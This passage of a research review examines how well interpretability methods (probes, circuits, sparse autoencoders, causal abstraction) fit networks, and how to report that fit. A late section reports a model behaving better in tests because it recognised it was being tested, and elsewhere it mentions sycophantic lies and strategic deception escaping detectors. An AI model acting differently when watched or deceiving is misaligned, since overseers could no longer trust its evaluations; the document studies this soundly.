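A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct position scores 4 points higher than each of $n$ other positions. Its softmax weight is then

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + n}$$

which is 0.85 for $n = 10$ and 0.35 for $n = 100$. The correct position has the largest weight both times, but in the second case about two thirds of the attention goes to other brackets, and together they can produce a wrong answer. One-hot attention ignores them. Friedman and colleagues found that on deep strings the original sometimes fails even though its highest weight is on the correct bracket, because too much of its attention goes elsewhere.

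This error is easy to miss because the simplified model follows a clear rule, "find the most recent open bracket", and gets more answers right than the network does. But the rule is meant to explain the network, and someone who used it to decide whether to trust the network on deeply nested input would be too optimistic.

Comparing accuracies doesn't expose the problem either. If a network is right on 75% of inputs and its simplified version on 80%, they could give the same answer on anywhere from 55% to 95% of inputs. Exposing the problem requires comparing their answers on each input, including those the network gets wrong.

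### Inputs on which two explanations disagree

The bracket task also shows what makes a new input informative. The depth at any point is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. One rule is to return to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. A cruder rule is to return to the most recent opening bracket whose depth has the same parity (odd or even) as the current depth.

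After `([]`, the depth is 1, and both rules return to the round bracket. After `([{}]`, the depth is again 1, but the cruder rule returns to the curly bracket, which opened at depth 3, so it predicts `}` where the other rule predicts `)`. Testing a thousand strings like `([]` would not reveal this difference.

A researcher using this test needs a guess at the alternative explanation, because new data chosen without one may not distinguish between the possible explanations. Friedman and colleagues also trained models to predict the next character of Java functions. Reducing the keys and queries lowered agreement more on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference. They suggest that in code written by people, the next bracket can often be predicted from context. If so, the more deeply nested functions hardly tested how the model matches brackets,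 and the high agreement on them is weak evidence for the simplification.

The gap in the code task was largest where the model had to copy a word from earlier in the function. Reducing one attention head from 64 dimensions to 16 cut agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the unseen languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which a model can often predict from the last few characters.

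The comparison also requires the network to produce sensible outputs on the new inputs. If those outputs are close to random, no simple explanation will match them, and the comparison can't show which explanation is better.

When a simplified model disagrees with the original on new inputs, it may have the wrong form or may have been fitted to too narrow a set of inputs. The natural next step is to refit it on the old and new inputs together. If a thorough search finds no fit that removes the error, the form is probably wrong. Friedman and colleagues expect refitting to close some of the gaps they found, but not those caused by features that matter for the output and account for little of the variance.

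### Probes for harmful requests and false statements

Linear probes can fail badly on data from new sources. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last-layer activations of seven language models to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on held-out prompts from the same data sets, but between 0% and 43% on harmful prompts from two other collections. Accuracy can fall below 50% because these collections contain only harmful prompts, so a probe that classifies every prompt as harmless scores zero.

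The researchers then tested whether the probes detect harm or just the typical wording of harmful prompts. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions of two collections, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had relied heavily on phrasing.

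Wang and colleagues take such results as a reason to doubt that the models represent harmfulness in a stable way, but the results are mostly evidence about the probes. Phrasing and harm were correlated in the training data, so a probe could use either. The models might have a direction for harm that these probes missed because phrasing was enough to fit the training data.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish true from false statements of five kinds, such as facts about the world and facts about fictional characters. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, on two kinds of lie. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, a prompt asked the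 model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement counted as the lie.

A probe trained on that second kind of lie scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, ranking them mostly backwards. We would expect this if the probe had learned literal truth from reversed labels.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the data sets together, it did well on every one. A single direction was therefore enough, and the earlier transfers failed because the training data did not determine which direction to pick. However, the joint probe was not tested on any kind of lie missing from its training data. Its direction could also be a sum of narrower directions, each of which varies only in its own kind of statement. Steering along the shared direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along the narrower ones improved them, so the model may not use the shared direction to produce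 true answers.

### Circuits that transfer and circuits that do not

Refitting on everything is even less conclusive for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and the connections between them. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, score a circuit $C$ by

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer, $G$ is the full network, and $\varnothing$ is the network with the whole circuit disabled. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the network. A score above 1 means that it does better, which is the same kind of misfit as with one-hot attention.

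They made 32 variants of four standard tasks by changing the wording, the complexity or the subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. They then tested each circuit on related variants. Of 136 pairs, 43 had circuits that transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. In one task, the model has to recall which object is in which box. A circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that models rely on different mechanisms at different places in a list.

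Rai and colleagues also searched for a single circuit on an equal mix of the box task and addition. In Llama 3.1 8B, this joint circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, while the circuits found on each task alone scored −0.17 and 0.12 on the other task. The joint circuit mostly combined the connections of the two single-task circuits, and only 2% of its connections were in neither. A circuit that works on both old and new inputs may therefore be a combination of two separate mechanisms.

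The same kind of test can also show that two circuits differ less than they seem to. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found only with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups retained at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Comparing only the circuits' structure could therefore have misled a researcher into thinking that the models copy rare words in a special way. As a check, the researchers trained small networks to use two different rules, and the same procedure detected the difference.

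They also found that the result depends on which connections are kept in the test. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected, so they test a larger circuit than the one they offer as the explanation. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### SAE features on new data

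Researchers usually pick SAE latents by how well they predict a concept on one data set. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable from the text provided. On the data set used for the search, the best latents were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. On four other data sets, the accuracy of both varied widely. Some latents recognised unsolvable equations well but did badly on yes-or-no questions.

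Some of the failures came from the search for latents. In one layer, the dictionary contained good latents for several of the new data sets, but they did not rank highest on the original data. Combining several top latents improved accuracy on the original data but did not beat the best single latent on the new data sets.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared classifiers built on SAE latents with ordinary logistic regression on eight shifted data sets, some translated into another language. The SAE classifiers often did worse. The researchers suspected that some latents were irrelevant to the concept, so they had a language model rank eight latents by their descriptions. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised AUROC by 0.024 on one data set and 0.052 on another, so irrelevant latents explain only part of the SAE classifiers' worse performance.

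New combinations of familiar features can also cause failures. Suppose two neurons store three features along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1.5, 1), and two features are active at a time. Features 1 and 2 together give (1, 1), and features 2 and 3 give (−1.5, 2). A probe trained on these two cases can detect feature 1 by checking that the first neuron is positive. But features 1 and 3 give (−0.5, 1), where the first neuron is negative, so the probe misses feature 1. Checking that the second neuron is below 1.5 works in all three cases, but both rules fit the training data equally well. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes such failures in linear probes and in SAEs, including SAEs trained with the true feature values. Sparse coding, which searches for the best few features separately on each input, recovered the features in the same toy example.

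Even the directions in the dictionary may fit new text poorly. If the main direction of the activations turns by 30 degrees, projecting onto the old direction loses $\sin^2 30° = 25\%$ of their squared length. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) refitted dictionaries to about 2,000 activations from new text and left the encoders unchanged. On prompts designed to provoke false answers, substituting a transcoder's output for the real one changed GPT-2's loss by 0.047 before the refit and 0.001 after. For an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, the change in loss fell only from 0.065 to 0.060. Their main comparisons include only shifted text, so they don't show how much of the original error the shift caused.

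A refit can also make the labels less reliable. Each latent is active on the same inputs as before, but its direction has changed, so it may affect the output differently. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that preserving a latent's activations does not guarantee that it keeps its meaning.

### Predicting the network's mistakes

Geiger and colleagues ask what follows if a network stores a variable only on the narrow range of inputs used to find it. One answer is to check whether the network stores the variable on each new input. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) did this for Llama 3 8B in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, the work that included the lira prices, using subspaces found with distributed alignment search (DAS). They ran the model on a new prompt and copied the part of its state that should hold the variable into runs on prompts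 it had answered correctly. When those runs then gave the answers that the variable implied, the researchers predicted that the model would also answer the new prompt correctly.

The tests covered ten kinds of shift across five tasks, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This method made the best predictions in eight of the ten. When the names in the indirect object task were in a different language, its AUROC was 0.997, against 0.767 for the model's own confidence and 0.607 for a probe on the last token. When the price task used a different currency, its AUROC was 0.856, against 0.631 for confidence and 0.627 for the probe. Confidence did better in one instruction-following setting, with an AUROC of 0.931 against 0.860 for this method.

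Subspaces with higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally gave better predictions, but this relationship no longer held as IIA approached 1. Some subspaces in early layers had very high IIA and still predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these early variables whether or not it goes on to answer correctly, so finding them intact on a new prompt gives little information about the later steps.

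## How studies report misfit, and proposals for better reporting

Readers can judge how well an explanation fits only from what its authors publish. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether papers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies networks' internal mechanisms, state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Many of these assumptions are about the form of the explanation. For example, researchers who attribute a behaviour to a single SAE latent assume that the dictionary's directions match the model's own features, and those who disable a few neurons to remove a concept assume that the network stores it nowhere else.

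### An audit of stated assumptions

For their main audit, from May 2026, Lin and Liu deliberately picked ten pioneering and recent papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing. One coder searched each paper and recorded four things:

- whether the abstract makes a causal claim and names a basis for it;
- whether the main text states the assumptions that the claim depends on;
- whether the authors test an assumption or examine what happens if it fails;
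- whether they offer a score, such as faithfulness or IIA, as causal support without stating the assumptions separately.

None of the ten papers had a section devoted to its assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four did not state them. No paper ran a test that could have refuted an assumption, though three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five relied on a score in place of stated assumptions, and three did so partly. The other two were critiques of interpretability methods.

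Two coders then labelled 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. But they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract would rarely mention such a section, so only the first ten papers provide evidence about main texts. Either 19 or 26 abstracts relied on a score, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders agreed for 17 of the 30 papers on whether the paper disclosed its assumptions, when chance alone would produce about 13 agreements. Another coder later relabelled the same papers and agreed with the earlier disclosure labels barely more often than chance.

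Lin and Liu acknowledge that their sample cannot show how common the problem is. Their strictest criterion, a dedicated section on assumptions, is a convention borrowed from econometrics, and authors can discuss assumptions without one. None of the four codes records whether a paper estimated how well the best explanation of its kind could fit. The audit therefore shows that ten prominent papers left much of their reasoning implicit, but not how often misfit goes unreported.

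Unstated assumptions can mislead readers. Lin and Liu cite 2025 work in which about a third of the latents in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Earlier SAE papers had assumed, without saying so, that there is one natural set of features, so readers were not warned which conclusions depended on that assumption.

### The usual scores and the residual risk

Papers do normally print a score, and each of the four usual scores measures a risk for some set of questions:

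| Method | Usual score | Questions that the score covers | Why a better explanation of the same form may exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree distillation | Fidelity | What does the network output on inputs like the test set? | Greedy search can miss it |
| Linear probe | Accuracy | What is the variable's value on these inputs? | Training uses limited data and a different loss |
| SAE | Explained variance | What is the activation vector? | Training can settle on the wrong directions |
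| Causal abstraction | IIA | What does the network output after these swaps? | The search for an alignment can fail |

One minus the score estimates the error of the explanation the researcher found. The best explanation in the class can't do worse, so this number is an estimated upper limit on that explanation's error, the residual risk. A high score on held-out data therefore shows that the form is adequate for the questions in the third column, but a low score could mean either that the form is inadequate or that the search missed a better explanation. The limit is tight for a linear regression probe with plenty of data, because least squares finds the best linear fit. It can be very loose for trees. For example, greedy search scores 50% on the parity of two bits, even though a tree can represent it exactly.

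The more common problem is that the table omits questions readers care about, such as whether each latent matches a concept or how the network computes its outputs.

**Fidelity.** *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists 34 works that measure a surrogate's fidelity by comparing its outputs with the original model's. Some calculate fidelity separately for each class when the classes are unbalanced, or only near one input. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying decision trees, defines fidelity at each leaf. Reporting it that way would help with the 16-leaf tree that imitates a comparison of two numbers. The tree's overall fidelity is 96.9%, but single leaves range from 75% to 98.3%, because the smallest leaves contain as much error as the largest. *ReasonX* describes high fidelity for the whole tree as "a key property that we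 need to assume".

**SAE scores.** According to *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, papers on new designs usually lead with the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Besides squared error, they often report the loss recovered:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the language model's normal loss, $H^*$ is its loss when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the activations. Suppose these are 2.0, 2.5 and 12.0. The SAE recovers 95% of the loss, even though its reconstruction raises the model's loss by a quarter. The score is high because replacing a whole layer with zeros raises the loss far more. *SAEBench* treats the trade-off as necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE.

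Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, point out that a low score for a latent's description can mean either that the latent has no coherent pattern or that the language model described a coherent pattern badly. Only the first is a fault of the SAE. Their software helps a person tell which is the case by showing several independent descriptions and scores side by side. It also flags pairs of latents that divide one concept arbitrarily, which no score for a single latent can reveal.

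*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, describes interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as the degree to which the algorithm faithfully abstracts the network. This interpretation is justified only for a stated set of swaps and a restricted kind of alignment map, because flexible maps can reach a perfect score on random networks.

### How precise the scores are

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that researchers typically report IIA as a single number, although it comes from a finite sample of swaps and often from a search with random elements. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to add an interval. For any score between 0 and 1, the average of $n$ independent tests lies within

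$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true average with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 1,000 swaps and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.043, so a measured IIA of 0.90 means a true value between about 0.86 and 0.94. Narrowing the margin to 0.01 would take about 18,400 swaps.

This interval assumes that the researcher fixed the number of swaps in advance. People often check results as they come in and stop when the results look convincing, which makes a lucky streak more likely to end up in the paper. Asiaee gives a wider interval that remains valid however often someone checks. In the simplest version, the margin after 1,000 swaps is 0.095 instead of 0.043. A more complex version adapts to the variance in the results and needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

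The interval applies only to the stated kind of swap. If a test swaps each variable with probability 0.1, most swaps change little, while a probability of 0.5 makes the changes much more severe. Asiaee treats these as different claims about the network, each with its own true IIA.

An interval around the score also doesn't show whether the explanation itself would stay the same. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that researchers seldom report how stable their circuits are. They resampled the data 100 times, repeated the whole search each time, and measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped. The overlap is the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two circuits, so two circuits of 100 connections that share 50 have an overlap of 1/3. The circuits changed substantially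 with the sample, the prompt wording and the search settings. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard recommend reporting such overlaps routinely.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeated the *SAEBench* tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The standard deviation for probing with one latent was 0.009, so two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by about 0.035 before the difference was reliable. Many papers report smaller gains than this for a new design. A version of the test with 113 data sets instead of five lowered the threshold to 0.004.

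Chanin also found that scores on two tests can move in the wrong direction. Both tests measure how removing selected latents affects a set of probes. With 500 latents removed, the scores fell as the SAE trained, as if an untrained SAE were better. Repeating such a test makes its estimate more precise, but the test still measures the wrong quantity.

### A reporting workflow

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that every paper report six things. The 16-leaf tree is a convenient example because its errors are known exactly:

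| What to report | For the 16-leaf tree |
|---|---|
| The task: questions, permitted explanations and error measure | Predict the network's output for inputs spread evenly over the unit square, using at most 16 leaves, and count disagreements |
| The residual risk | At most 3.1% |
| Whether the explanation is unique | No: the mirror-image tree, with horizontal strips, is exactly as good |
| The uncertainty | With 10,000 test inputs, a standard error of 0.17 percentage points |
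| A comparison with nulls | The best constant answer is wrong on 50%; trees fitted to randomised networks would be a further comparison |
| The scope of the claim | Predicts outputs on this square; makes no claim about thresholds inside the network |

A reader of the right-hand column would be much less likely to conclude that something changes in the network when $x_1$ passes 0.5. The first and last rows account for most of this difference, and neither requires an experiment.

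The second row uses "at most" because, strictly, a researcher can report only the risk of the explanation that the search found. The paper doesn't mention this limit when it asks for the residual risk "of the selected explanation". If that risk is high, the researcher should also report what other searches or richer forms they tried, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the form or the search caused it.

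*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that when several explanations fit equally well, researchers report all of them. It gives an example from translation into Spanish, where a model has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose a neuron triggers the masculine form, and all the doctors in the data are men. "Detects doctors" and "detects men" then describe the neuron equally well, but only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. A paper that reported only one description would imply, without evidence, that the model does or does not make this inference. Testing the neuron on sentences about female doctors and male nurses would distinguish between the two descriptions.

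The workflow need not take much computation, since resampling can reuse stored activations and some null comparisons take a single run of the network or less. Under the paper's proposal, researchers can use other notation as long as they can state their questions, permitted explanations and error measure.

Lin and Liu propose a narrower rule for papers that make causal claims. Authors would say in the abstract that the claim is causal and how they support it, number their assumptions in the main text, test at least one or say what would refute it, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. For a circuit, one assumption might be that swapping activations does not open a normally inactive pathway. Makelov and colleagues later raised the problem of such pathways, and Lin and Liu argue that reviewers would have had a reason to ask about it earlier if the assumption had been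 stated.

Any such list can become a formality, as Lin and Liu admit. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn that a completed checklist may create a false sense of rigour. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but that their methods made their results incomparable. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can attach replications, failed attempts and criticisms to a paper after publication. If people used it, such a platform could expose a misfit that the original authors had no reason to look for.

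### Ranking a score among random networks

For the comparison with nulls, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a Monte Carlo test. The researcher makes $B$ copies of the network with random weights, runs the complete method on each, and counts how many copies score at least as high as the trained network. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

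where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the trained network's score and $T_b$ is the score of copy $b$.

Suppose a probe is 80% accurate on the trained network and between 71% and 79% accurate on 20 random copies. If the trained network were just another random draw, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking. The chance of it coming first, and so the p-value, is 1/21, or 0.048. If one copy had scored 81%, the p-value would be 2/21, or 0.095.

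With $B$ copies, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 copies are just enough for the usual 5% threshold, and only if the trained network beats all of them. With 100 copies, the smallest value is 0.0099, and the result stays below 5% even if four copies match the trained network. A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so testing 12 layers requires a p-value of at most 0.05/12 and therefore at least 239 copies.

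The p-value depends only on how the trained network ranks against the 20 copies. If the copies had all scored between 79.0% and 79.4% and the trained network 79.5%, the p-value would still be 0.048, even though training had added almost nothing. Studies should therefore report the size of the gap alongside the p-value.

Rejecting this null shows that the score depends on training, but not that the explanation has the right form. For example, the linear probes for the colour of Othello discs did better on the trained network than on a random one, so they might well have passed this test even though colour was the wrong variable.

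The test is more useful against explanations that fit everything. If an alignment map reaches an IIA of 100% on the trained network and on all 20 copies, every copy ties with the trained network and the p-value is 21/21, or 1. But a high p-value doesn't prove that an explanation is false. A variable may be easy to read from the input and remain so after random layers, or a small tree may describe the outputs of trained and random networks equally well.

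Other nulls test different claims, and some are useless for a given method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives random rotation of the activations as one option, which mixes the neurons but preserves all distances. This works well for testing claims about individual neurons. But an ordinary linear probe can rotate its weights to match, so it scores the same on every rotated copy and the p-value is 1 whatever the network has learned. The paper calls passing such tests "a low bar".

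### Exploration, usefulness and the choice of questions

The workflow is not meant for exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. Someone who notices a circle in a plot of activations doesn't need a p-value to find it interesting. Csordás and colleagues, for example, first thought of onion codes after plotting a network's gates. Once a paper presents the hypothesis as a finding, though, it needs a test on data that did not suggest it.

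A more fundamental objection is that fit may be the wrong goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that researchers should judge even ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks "via empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error". The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and improved their reconstruction scores, but could not say what a lower, non-zero error meant or what error would be low enough. It learned more from tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE latents would hold up better on new kinds of data, but this was mostly false.

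The team's main example is Anthropic's 2025 testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers computed a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers understood the model only very incompletely, and SAEs did no better than the simple direction.

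This is a strong argument against explained variance as a goal, and the residual risk has no built-in cut-off that would answer it. The argument is weaker against measuring fit in general, because a task is also a set of questions with an error measure, and the team accepts predicting the effect of an intervention as a task. The team rejects questions about reconstructing activations because nobody needed them answered.

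A useful result still needs comparisons. If subtracting random directions of the same length had also raised the rate to 8%, the result would not have been evidence about awareness of testing. A direction can also be useful without describing how the model works. Someone who uses it only to change behaviour makes no claim that could be misspecified, unless they add that the model represents this awareness as a single direction.

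Tasks can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a broadly favourable response, warns that the harder researchers optimise for such a task, the further it is likely to drift from the real goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and argues that a field that pursues both understanding and task scores will end up pursuing only the scores. Surrogates have a similar problem when they fit well on the inputs used to build them but fail elsewhere. The remedy in both cases is to test on different inputs, which the Google DeepMind team also recommends.

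The last objection is that authors can choose questions that favour their explanation. For example, an author could fit a straight line to the parabola and truthfully report only the nearly perfect fit between 2 and 3. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its workflow doesn't prevent this. The workflow does require authors to report which question they chose, so that readers interested in other inputs can see that the score doesn't cover them.

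Choosing the questions before seeing any results would give more protection. The paper mentions that psychology adopted this practice, called pre-registration, after many of its findings failed to replicate. It would be easy to apply to the swaps in an IIA test or the inputs in a fidelity test. However, researchers can't make an explanation look unique by choosing a narrow set of questions. If some explanation answers every question perfectly, removing questions can't reduce the number of perfect explanations.
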